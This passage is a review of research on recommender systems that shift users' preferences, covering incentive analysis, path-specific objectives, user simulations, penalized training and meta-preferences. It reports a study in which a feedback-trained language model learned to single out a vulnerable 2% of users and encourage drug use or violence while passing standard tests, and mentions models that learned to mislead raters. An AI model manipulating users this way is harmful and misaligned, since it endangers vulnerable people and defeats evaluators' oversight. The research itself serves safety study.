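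By this criterion, the cycling feed trained on single clicks has no control incentive, because its recommendations affect the user's later taste, which has no effect on the score. Scoring ten evenings adds that missing link, and with it the incentive to make him fond of arguments. For the feed scored on average accuracy over time, the recommendations affect the score through who remains in the audience. A causal diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing one requires knowing the causal structure.

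Everitt and colleagues also describe a redesign that removes the arrow. The system earns reward for clicks predicted by a separately trained model instead of actual clicks. If that model predicts what the original user would click, a change in the user's opinions can no longer raise the reward. The model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, so the researchers suggest training it on posts offered one at a time.

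Everitt's definition deliberately leaves out side effects. Even if every best policy changes a variable in the same way, there is no control incentive if that variable never affects the score. The broader definition by Carroll and colleagues also counts side effects that every best policy causes. The one-click cycling feed therefore creates an incentive under their definition but not under Everitt's. A claim that a feed has "no incentive" to change its users is ambiguous unless it specifies the definition.

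### Removing one path from the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the diagram into a training method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their method scores each action by its effects on reward along paths that don't pass through the delicate part.

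To avoid rewarding a system for changing users' preferences, the designer scores each action as if those preferences had developed independently of it. The designer can simulate how a user's preferences would develop under a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, the designer can assume a simple rule for how preferences usually develop, or treat them as fixed at their present value.

In a small game that shows this result, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained on a path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate part, takes the long way and earns 1. If a random slip makes this agent push the person anyway, it then takes the short way because the path is clear. So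 it still responds to the person's position, even though it doesn't try to move the person to earn more.

The method has mixed results on the ten-session examples in the previous section. The user's state is the only link between sessions in those examples, so cutting that link makes a system with any horizon choose the same items as a myopic one. It no longer chooses the habit-forming item that starts at 3, because without credit for the habit's growth that item always scores below a solid item worth 4. It still chooses the item that starts at 5, and the habit grows just as much as before. The habit is now a side effect, but the user loses the same amount of sleep. If the designer treats trust as delicate too, the system goes back to showing clickbait, since the loss of trust no longer lowers its score. The choice of which paths to cut therefore matters a great deal. In their recommender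 experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate and leave loyalty in the score, assuming that earning loyalty through good service is acceptable.

That experiment reruns the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues with 100 random starts. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that population-based training uses for selection, so the fix acts on the outer loop. All three ways of estimating the user's natural development slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because simulated users always grow fonder of what they see. In the same experiment, context swapping at first slowed learning, and with it the drift, but later improved accuracy and produced more drift.

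Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but is unlikely to open by accident. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions, but note that stability is hard to prove and that a single counterexample can disprove it. Stability could fail, they explain, if the content that most interests a person, given their present views, also happens to radicalize them. A recommender would then radicalize them simply by serving their interests.

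To use the method on real people, designers would have to measure beliefs and preferences they can only partly observe. Experiments alone generally cannot identify the effect the method depends on over more than one step, so designers must rely on simulation or extra assumptions. Somebody must also decide which parts of a person are delicate.

An incidental shift in users does not affect the system's score, so preventing user changes from affecting the score cannot reduce it. A designer can instead restrict what the system may show or penalize shifts in users' preferences. However, a penalty gives the system an incentive to keep people as they are, or as they would have become without the system, which brings back Krueger and colleagues' worry about resisting changes that follow from good arguments.

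## Simulations of recommenders and the users they change

How people respond to what they see determines how much a feed changes them by accident, and how much more it changes them when the change improves its results. Researchers can't run a feed on volunteers for ten years while holding everything else fixed, so they simulate both the feed and its users. A typical simulation has one rule for how users choose from a list of recommendations and another for how exposure changes them. In each round, of which there may be thousands, the recommender offers items, the simulated users choose, the exposure rule updates the users, and the recommender retrains on their choices. The simulated news feed by Krueger and colleagues worked roughly like this.

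Some well-known simulations leave out the exposure rule, so their users' tastes cannot change. They show how much a feed can narrow what people consume even when their tastes stay the same.

### Retraining when tastes stay fixed

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user consumes one item they haven't consumed before. Users know on average 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they multiply that known value by n^−0.8, where n is the item's place in the list. A user therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if its known value is more than six times as high.

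The recommenders that Chaney and colleagues simulated included one that ranks items by popularity, one that follows the choices of a user's friends, one that matches items' attributes to the user's record, and one that infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's choices. For comparison, they added a random recommender and an ideal one that uses each item's true value to each user. In one condition, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and ran 50 more. In the other, the recommenders retrained every round for 90 rounds, on choices that their earlier lists had influenced.

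To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one whose profile in the recommender's model was most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common score 20/80, or 0.25. Similar users overlap even with ideal recommendations, so only overlap beyond that level counts as homogenization.

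After a single round of training, a small excess similarity between users' choices appeared and soon faded. With constant retraining, it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, and users got no corresponding gain in value. Users who did worst compared with the ideal also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to correct for the influence of earlier recommendation lists reduced the similarity and raised the value users got.

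All of these recommenders are myopic, because they score an item only by how well it suits the user now. But there is no preference shift here, incidental or incentivized, though an analyst with only the click logs might conclude that users' tastes had narrowed.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. In each round, a recommender gave every user a list of films. The program picked one at random, favoring higher-ranked films, and added it to the user's record with a made-up rating. With all three recommenders tested, the average popularity of the recommended films kept rising, and the mix of genres in people's records kept moving further from where it began. Men had supplied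 three-quarters of the original ratings, and women's records moved further from their starting point than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues explain the rise in popularity with a calculation. If a dataset has D ratings, and K new ones go to films whose popularity exceeds the average by θ, the average rises by Kθ/(D + K). With a million ratings, 6,000 new ones and an excess of 500 ratings per film, it rises by about 3, and the next round starts from that higher average. The argument assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it shows how an existing bias towards popular films compounds but not why the bias exists. They also state that their simulation changes the system's representation of users' preferences, not the preferences themselves.

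*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates users who pick one of 30 recommended items at random, regardless of taste, and rate it about 4 out of 5. The researchers ran eight algorithms and a popularity baseline for 50 rounds on four datasets. Nearly every algorithm spread its recommendations less evenly over the catalogue as the rounds went on, though one exception was a neural model on the smallest dataset. On Epinions, a dataset of product ratings, a random recommender would add about one rating per product per round, but the products that the algorithms recommended gained popularity markedly faster. Because the users express no preferences, the growing concentration must come from the algorithms retraining on choices from their own lists.

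This study also tested two corrections that reorder a finished list. One gives more places to less popular items, and the other matches the list to the mix of popular and obscure items in the user's history. Both kept popularity bias lower for all 50 rounds on the larger MovieLens dataset, but only at strong settings. On Epinions, where each product has few ratings, they sometimes had little effect.

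### When exposure changes the user

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulate a user whose tastes change with what the recommender shows. The user has an interest μ in each of 100 items, which can be positive or negative, and clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). Each time an item is shown, the simulation adds an amount δ to the user's interest in it if the user clicks and subtracts δ otherwise. Each item has its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. The recommender shows five items at each of 5,000 steps.

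Suppose an item has a δ of 0.01 and the user's interest in it starts at 1. The user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises the interest by 0.0046 on average. As the interest grows, the user clicks more often and the growth speeds up. After about 500 showings, the interest is near 5 and the user clicks more than 99% of the time. If the interest had started at −1, it would have fallen just as fast.

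Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if they move without limit from where they began. They prove that this happens whenever interest changes by bounded steps and tends steadily to rise once it is high enough and to fall once it is low enough. In their simulation, these conditions hold only for items with a positive δ. If δ is negative, a click makes the user like the item less, as with a joke heard too often, and interest tends back towards zero. The researchers state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but for about half of their items this does not follow from the theorem. The error matters little to their comparison, because most of the recommenders soon settle on items with a positive δ.

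They compared five recommenders:

- *Random* picks any five items.
- *Oracle* knows the user's present interests and shows the five highest.
- *Optimal Oracle* ignores present interest and shows the five items with the largest δ, which maximizes clicks in the long run.
- *UCB* and *Thompson sampling* estimate each item's click rate from past showings while still trying items they are unsure about.

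Interests moved fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every recommender except Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. Random shows each item roughly 250 times in 5,000 steps, so no interest can move by more than 2.5, while a recommender that always shows the same five items can move the user's interest in each by up to 50.

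Random and Oracle are not rewarded for changing the user, so the drift they cause is incidental. Optimal Oracle picks items based on how much the user will come to like them, so the drift it causes is incentivized, and the difference in drift speed between it and Oracle shows how much the incentive adds. UCB and Thompson sampling are harder to classify. They treat click rates as fixed and don't plan to change the user, but they show an item more often after the user has come to like it, because its click record has improved.

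The size of these movements can be misleading. A user with an interest of 5 already clicks on almost every showing, so going from 5 to 50 barely changes what the user does, although an interest of 50 would take far longer to reverse.

The researchers also tested ways to slow the drift. Adding a little random noise to Oracle's rankings made the drift faster, because the noise uncovered items with a larger δ, but adding more noise slowed it again. Growing the catalogue in proportion to time stopped the drift under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not under either oracle, which kept recommending the same kinds of item however many new ones arrived.

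### When the recommender gains from the change

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that looks ahead speeds up a drift that would happen anyway. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a case where looking ahead leads the recommender to show people things they don't want. They define *user tampering* as a recommender changing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. They say a trained recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

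Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When the recommender shows users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side. This rule is a simplified version of findings from studies in which heavy exposure to opposing content on social media made people more polarized. The simulation caps every click probability at 75%.

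The recommender was trained with Q-learning, counting rewards over all 30 steps, on a population of five users who ranged from strongly left to strongly right. With a left-wing user, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and then it returned to left-wing ones. It tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

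A made-up version of the rule shows why this earns more clicks. Suppose that each opposing article raises the user's chance of clicking on their own side by a tenth of its current value, up to a cap of 75%. Showing the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Seven right-wing articles shown first earn only 0.7 clicks but raise the chance from 40% to 75%, so the remaining 23 left-wing articles earn about 17, for a total of about 18. A myopic recommender would not give up clicks on the first seven articles. Once it had identified the user's side, it would show only left-wing articles and leave the user unchanged, so the whole shift is incentivized.

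Kasirzadeh and Evans chose ordinary Q-learning over the deep version that platforms would use because the ordinary version provably converges on the best policy. A deep learner might have converged on a harmless policy instead. Their experiment therefore shows that tampering is the best policy under their rule and that a learner can find it, but it does not show how readily a commercial system would find it.

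Systems that plan ahead can also help people make changes they want. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Vandeputte and others in which a system coaches simulated users towards healthier food. Strategies that planned ahead were better at changing what these users ate.

In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2023) study the general question of how far a recommender can steer a person whose preferences depend on their past choices. In each round the recommender offers a menu of k items, and the person picks item i with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the scores on the menu. The scores depend on a memory of past choices, in which the weight of each choice is multiplied by γ every round. (In the earlier formulas, γ instead discounted the system's future.) For example, if a man has watched a gardening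 video and then two cycling videos, cycling makes up two-thirds of his memory when γ is 1 and six-sevenths when γ is 1/2.

The recommender cannot just give people the item that brings it the most reward, because they choose from a menu of k items. If a person scores all items equally, even an item on every menu is chosen only one time in k. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare algorithms with mixes of items that a recommender could lead a person to choose. It can bring about some mixes whatever the person remembers, and far more if choosing an item tends to make the person like it more. In that case, roughly speaking, if memory is long and scores change smoothly, some algorithm can get nearly as much long-run reward as the best mix of items, as long as a small share of that mix is spread evenly over all items. For a person with a short memory and no such tendency, they prove that no algorithm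 can reliably match even the mixes that are always achievable, unless it has an impractically long time to learn.

These results concern the recommender's reward, and the theory does not account for any harm to the person from where they end up. It does show that the rule for how exposure changes a person determines how much power a patient recommender has. In particular, the tendency that makes ordinary exposure self-reinforcing also makes deliberate steering possible.

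*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that chat assistants can have the same incentive within a single conversation, though it tested small models that are now long out of date. A language model was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging them. The model learned to identify these users from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sound advice. If encouragement raised those users' approval from 20% to 90%, the average rating would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, but training would still favour it because ratings from the other 98% would not fall. The harm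 is therefore hard to see in the average, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity gave the same scores before and after the training with 2% of users. Longer horizons of up to ten steps made training unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The ratings came from other language models, though Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters.

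### A recommender that discourages long sessions

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate habits instead of opinions. Their user has two systems for valuing an action. A habitual system learns from how actions have paid off in the past, and a deliberate system plans ahead. A parameter β sets the balance:

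value of an action = β × (deliberate value) + (1 − β) × (habitual value)

Suppose opening the app has a habitual value of 10 and a deliberate value of 2, while going for a walk has values of 3 and 8. If β, the weight on deliberate value, is 0.3, a user values the app at 7.6 and the walk at 4.5, so they open the app. If β is 0.7, the values are 4.4 and 6.5, and the same user goes for a walk.

The simulated user moves between healthy activities, short and long sessions on social media, and the bad after-effects of long ones. A short session has a 50% chance of becoming a long one. The recommender has two modules. *PutIn* gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. *PutOut* gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. The *paired* version updates both modules after every interaction, so each also learns from the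 other's results. The baseline has a second PutIn module instead of PutOut.

The team ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. Under the baseline, most users for whom nearly all content was addictive ended up overusing the service, while those for whom little of it was addictive gradually left. Adding PutOut reduced overuse, but many users then left altogether, so a company would have little reason to adopt it. Slowing PutIn's learning helped, and the paired version did best, with more users alternating between short sessions and healthy activities. Livella and colleagues do not give effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how much engagement a company would keep.

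The modules learn from the user's responses and do not plan to build a habit, so any habit that forms under the baseline is largely incidental. PutOut still works on such habits because its score includes a penalty for long sessions that the engagement score leaves out. This requires the designer to be able to tell when use has become harmful, which is easy in the simulation because the researchers decided which states count as prolonged use and what follows from them.

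### How much the rules decide

The table compares the simulations by the assumptions that drive them.

| Simulation | How a user chooses | What exposure changes | What the recommender gets credit for | Shift in the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | By own value and place in the list | Nothing | Fit with past choices | None |
| Mansoury and colleagues | By place in the list | Only the system's record | Fit with past choices | None |
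| Holzleitner and colleagues | At random from 30 items | Only the system's record | Fit with past choices | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | By interest in the item | Interest, up or down after each showing | Current clicks; long-run clicks for Optimal Oracle | Incidental; incentivized for Optimal Oracle |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | By political leaning | Own-side clicking, after opposing articles | Clicks over 30 recommendations | Incentivized |
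| Livella and colleagues | By habit and deliberation | The user's habits | Immediate responses | Largely incidental under the baseline |

When users' tastes can change, small changes to the rule for how they change can reverse the result. Suppose that, in the made-up version of the tampering example, articles from the user's own side are the ones that polarize. A myopic recommender now shows the strongly left-wing user left-wing articles because those get the most clicks, and the chance of a click rises from 40% to the cap of 75% within seven articles. The user ends up as polarized as before, but as a side effect of maximizing immediate clicks. A recommender that looked 30 steps ahead would show the same articles, so shortening its horizon would not help.

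Jiang and colleagues give a similar comparison in their appendix. Under a simpler rule, each showing changes an interest from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k and b are both 0.1, an interest that starts at 1 reaches about 234 after 50 showings. If k is −0.1 and b is still 0.1, an interest that starts at 1 stays there, and one that starts anywhere else drifts towards 1, so no recommender can push it away for good. The simulation cannot show which sign k has for real people and videos, and k may well differ between a taste for cycling and a belief about vaccines.

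Simulation results also depend on how users are assumed to choose. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and others that varied how heavily simulated users relied on recommendations. Heavier reliance made the items they consumed more relevant but less diverse, and the system's accuracy improved less over time. Simulated users can also rate films too generously. Under the rating formula that Mansoury and colleagues give, a user whose ratings average 3.7 with a spread of 1 would give a film that averages 3.5 a score of about 7.2, which the program cuts to the maximum of 5. Such users almost never give a popular film a low rating, so the system gets little feedback that could correct its recommendations.

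The concentration on popular items appeared whether simulated users chose by taste and rank, by rank alone or at random. Chaney and colleagues also found that their results held for other formulas for the effect of rank. Retraining a system on its own recommendations therefore probably narrows what a catalogue offers people, though not always and not by a known amount. Claims about changed tastes have no such support, because each simulation tried only one kind of user response, and none estimated that response from how people had actually changed. A designer who wants to penalize harmful shifts in a real feed has to estimate how users respond from their behaviour, rather than take the response rule from one of these simulations.

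## Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

Platforms already record the lists of items they offer and what people choose from them. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on recommender systems uses records of this kind to estimate how a person's preferences respond to a feed. With such estimates, a company could forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. It could also train the recommender with a penalty for preference changes that differ from a few trusted ones.

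### Learning how users change

The method starts with a neural network that predicts a person's next choice from the lists they have seen and the choices they have made. Many platforms train such networks, but this one first estimates the person's current preferences. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, then combines that estimate with the next list to give the probability that the person will choose each item. Training compares those probabilities with the person's actual choice. The records don't include preferences, so the network has to infer preferences that would explain the recorded choices. Because it does this at every point in many people's histories, it also learns how preferences tend to change after different kinds of lists.

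The experiments used this choice model:

probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the list) × e^(β × engagement with x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Engagement measures how well the item suits the person, and β sets how closely choices follow preferences. If β is 0, the person picks at random. The share term helps distinguish a change in the person's preferences from a change in the items shown. If nine in ten items on a list are heated arguments and the rest are about cycling, somebody who likes both equally will choose an argument 90% of the time, and the network should infer no special taste for arguments. If the list is split evenly, the same 90% indicates a strong taste for them.

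Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption like this is close to unavoidable, because otherwise nothing connects clicks to preferences, but it is easy to get wrong. When they gave the network a moderately wrong β, it still predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation using the true rules of the simulation, but larger errors made its predictions worse. A poor choice model also predicts clicks poorly, so an engineer could spot the problem in real data. However, the engineer could not use click data to distinguish between two sets of preferences that would lead to the same choices.

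To forecast one person's future, the program feeds their history to the network, which estimates their current preferences. The new recommender produces a list, and the choice model samples a choice from it. The program adds both to the history and repeats the process. Each run gives one possible future, and the forecast is the average of many runs. The network must handle histories that the old recommenders never produced, so the method works best if the platform's records come from many different recommenders.

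A forecast that starts from a person's current preferences can miss harmful shifts that have already happened. If the current feed has pushed someone's preferences to an extreme, a new feed that would have done the same may appear to change nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, which uses a person's later choices to estimate their initial preferences, then simulates a different recommender from that point. The network did somewhat worse at this, but penalized training depends on it because the penalty compares a person's preferences with what they would be by now under another feed.

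### Safe shifts and the penalty

Predicting a change in users' preferences is not enough to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few *safe shifts* that they are fairly willing to trust, rather than trying to define bad changes, and flag a recommender for closer inspection if its users end up far from those shifts.

One candidate baseline is no change from the person's initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, which would ideally be how preferences change in someone who could see everything in the catalogue, take it all in and choose freely. Nobody can do this, so there is no data on it. The paper instead uses a person whose recommender picks items at random, since random picks at least don't steer the person.

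The distance from a safe shift is calculated as follows. Let xₜ be the item a person chooses at step t and uₜ their preferences at that step. Each is a list of numbers, and the engagement is their product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

engagement at step t = uₜ · xₜ

In the experiments, preferences and items are arrows of length 1 that differ only in direction, so the engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the item points the same way as the preferences, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Let sₜ be the preferences that the person would have had at step t under a safe shift. The distance is

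D = sum over all steps of E[uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ]

where E is the average over the random choices people make. D is the amount by which the chosen items suit the person as they now are better than they would have suited the "safe" version of that person.

If a person's preferences drift from 130 degrees to 230, an item at 230 degrees earns 1 from the present person and cos 100° = −0.17 from the original one, so it adds 1.17 to D. An item at 180 degrees earns 0.64 from both and adds nothing, although the person has moved by 100 degrees. An item at 130 degrees would add −1.17. D measures whether the earlier person would object to the present feed, so unlike an ordinary distance, it can be zero or negative even when preferences have shifted.

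Training subtracts two such distances from engagement, one measured from the initial preferences u₀ and one from the natural preferences nₜ. With weights a and b on the two penalties, the terms rearrange to

(1 − a − b)(uₜ · xₜ) + a(u₀ · xₜ) + b(nₜ · xₜ)

at each step. If a + b is less than 1, dividing by (1 − a − b) gives the form that the paper uses:

penalized objective = sum over all steps of E[uₜ · xₜ + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(nₜ · xₜ)]

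The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much a person's initial preferences and natural preferences (those they would have developed under a random feed) count relative to their present ones. Carroll and colleagues set both weights to 1, which corresponds to a = b = 1/3, so all three sets of preferences count equally in evaluating each item.

### A test on simulated users

The test needs people whose true preferences are known, so the paper simulates them. The network learned only from choice histories, which a real platform would have. The paper used 7,500 histories of ten choices each to train it and another 2,500 to check it.

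Each simulated user starts with preferences near 130 degrees, give or take about 20. Users expect future lists to resemble whatever was most common in the last one, and their preferences drift towards ones that such lists would satisfy, though they also give weight to what they like now. The parameter β sets how closely their choices follow their preferences, and it peaks at 1 around 80 degrees and at 4 around 270 degrees. Offered one item that scores 1 and another that scores 0, a user picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% if β is 4. A recommender can therefore score highest with users near 270 degrees, whose choices are the most predictable.

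With a random feed, these users drift mostly towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-run engagement moves them in the opposite direction and concentrates them in one narrow region. The myopic recommender moves them in that direction too, but less far.

The table gives the average total over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained directly on those users. The last column is the sum of the other three, apart from rounding.

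| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences | Summed metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

D, measured from the initial preferences, is the first number in each row minus the second. It is 7.57 for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender and 3.72 for the myopic one. By this measure, about half of the gap appears without any reward for looking ahead, so shortening the horizon would leave much of the problem in place.

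The penalized long-horizon recommender has the highest summed metric, but it was trained to maximize that sum, so this result alone is not very informative. More importantly, its users stayed visibly closer to both safe shifts. Its engagement is 30% lower than that of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, and also lower than that of the plain myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company would notice either difference.

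For the penalized long-horizon recommender, D from the initial preferences is −0.93 because its items suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. The penalty still applies after the gap has closed, and can keep favouring the earlier preferences at the expense of the current ones.

More strangely, the penalized myopic recommender gets more engagement than the unpenalized one. Neither plans for total engagement, so changing what the recommender optimizes at each step can raise the total by chance, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

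### Training on the learned users

A company could not use a half-trained recommender on real people to collect these scores. The paper therefore repeats the training with the learned network in place of the simulated users, then tests the resulting recommenders on the simulated users themselves. The penalized long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 on the summed metric, nearly as high as it did when trained on them directly, while the unpenalized one scored 3.36.

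A company would not see those true scores either. It would have only the network's estimates, which were 15.15 for the penalized recommender and 7.17 for the unpenalized one. The estimates rank the two correctly, and when the directly trained pair was included, they also placed both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones. But the estimate for the harmful, unpenalized recommender was more than twice its true score. On the natural-preference part alone, the network estimated 1.48 where the truth was −1.83, so it predicted that people on a random feed would mildly like items they would in fact dislike. If such errors usually favor the recommenders that change people most, a safety check with a fixed pass mark could approve a bad one even though the ranking is correct.

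These results come from simulated users, which limits how far they apply to real ones. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say not every real setting will be like that. They expect real preferences to depend on people's beliefs about the world as well as on what people think the next list of recommendations will contain, so a network may need far more varied data to learn how preferences change. They defend the simulation on the grounds that real people's true preferences are never observable, so only a simulation can show whether the network recovers them. With real users, a company could at least check whether the network predicts their choices under a recommender that was not in its training data.

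Neither this paper nor its 2024 successor by Carroll and colleagues tests the approach on real people. The 2024 paper still lists work with real human data as a future direction.

### Is a random feed natural?

A random feed is a poor stand-in for life without a recommender, in which a person might read a newspaper, ask friends or go outside. Random selection also depends on what is in the catalogue. If creators have learned that arguments get recommended, and six in ten new videos are therefore arguments, six in ten videos in a random feed will be arguments too, and their effect on people will be counted as natural. In the test, the random feed itself moved people some way from where they began.

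Carroll and colleagues present their baseline of safe shifts as an approximation and say that designers can substitute other safe shifts or use several together. When a large distance from the baseline leads only to closer inspection, a poor baseline mostly produces false alarms. This is harder to defend when the distance is used in training, because a false alarm then steers the recommender away from something harmless or even good.

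The 2024 paper has the same difficulty, since it defines influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. In its clickbait example, "doing nothing" means showing news, on the grounds that a feed ranked by readers' votes would show news. Carroll and colleagues admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### People who want to change

Using initial preferences as the standard penalizes any change in what people want. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they include the natural shift partly for this reason. But using the natural shift as a standard can also discourage beneficial changes. A student on a random feed might never reach the linear algebra videos that would have changed her mind about mathematics, so a recommender that led her to them would be penalized.

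Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, explicitly raise this objection to the random-feed baseline and extend it to methods that remove causal paths from the score, like that of Farquhar and colleagues. They think penalizing the wrong kind of shift is promising, but that neither a baseline nor a causal diagram can show which kind is wrong. Some people like how a feed has changed them, so to separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, a system needs information about people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences.

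A familiar example of a meta-preference is a guilty pleasure, such as a film somebody enjoys but wishes they didn't. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that moved him towards mushroom recipes would shift his preferences in a direction he wants, while one that kept serving his present taste would trap him in a preference he wants to change. People also care how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning or trying things, but object to the same changes when somebody else engineers them without permission.

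Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict an item's effect on a user, it might ask whether the user is comfortable with that effect before showing the item, much as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then say that it was a passing mood.

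Such a warning requires a forecast of how an item will change the person, which the 2022 method tries to supply, so the two proposals are more compatible than the tone of the objection suggests. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant changes what somebody wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Meta-preferences do change, though, for instance after a serious illness, and Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change them and then obtain the person's honest consent to the preference shift it was promoting. How easily it could do so is unknown.

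The 2024 formalism cannot directly represent meta-preferences, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Its reward functions score actions but not changes from one reward function to another, so the only way a person can object to being changed is to give low scores to the actions that change them.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

The penalized objective counts the person's present, initial and natural preferences. The 2024 paper compares eight other ways to choose which preferences count, using small invented cases in which the system can change the person's reward function.

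One case is Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist. Another is Derek, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose one great ambition is to be a poet. He doesn't pursue it if left alone, but an assistant can push him into it, and once he is living as a poet he hates it. A third is a reader who at first trusts headlines and likes clickbait, but loses that trust after seeing clickbait. In a fourth, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. A digital trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want while she is tired, but once she is energized she wishes to be nudged even when tired.

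The table shows what the best policy does under each objective if the interaction lasts more than a couple of steps and Bob starts with his natural views, Derek with his ambition, the reader with their trust, and Diana on the couch.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Shown conspiracies | Left alone | News until the last step | Nudged |
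| Final reward | The person at the end | Shown conspiracies | Pushed until the last step | News | Nudged |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed | Clickbait | Left alone |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | Left alone | Pushed | Clickbait | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their reward functions unchanged | Left alone | Left alone | News | Left alone |
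| Myopic reward | The present person, for the present step only | Left alone | Pushed | Clickbait while trust lasts | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Left alone | Left alone | News | Left alone |

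Final reward gives a system the most freedom to change a person's preferences, because the person's earlier views don't count. Even a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile. In Derek's case, the best policy makes him live as a poet, then stops influencing him at the last step so that he admires poets again when he gives his final evaluation. Ordinary training on human feedback comes close to this objective because it uses retrospective ratings.

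Initial reward removes the incentive to make people easier to please, but the system can still change them. Derek initially rates a poet's life highly, so the system pushes him into one, and once there he rates every further step −10. Initial reward can also lock in a person's existing preferences. If a designer measures Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he recovers. The paper describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them himself.

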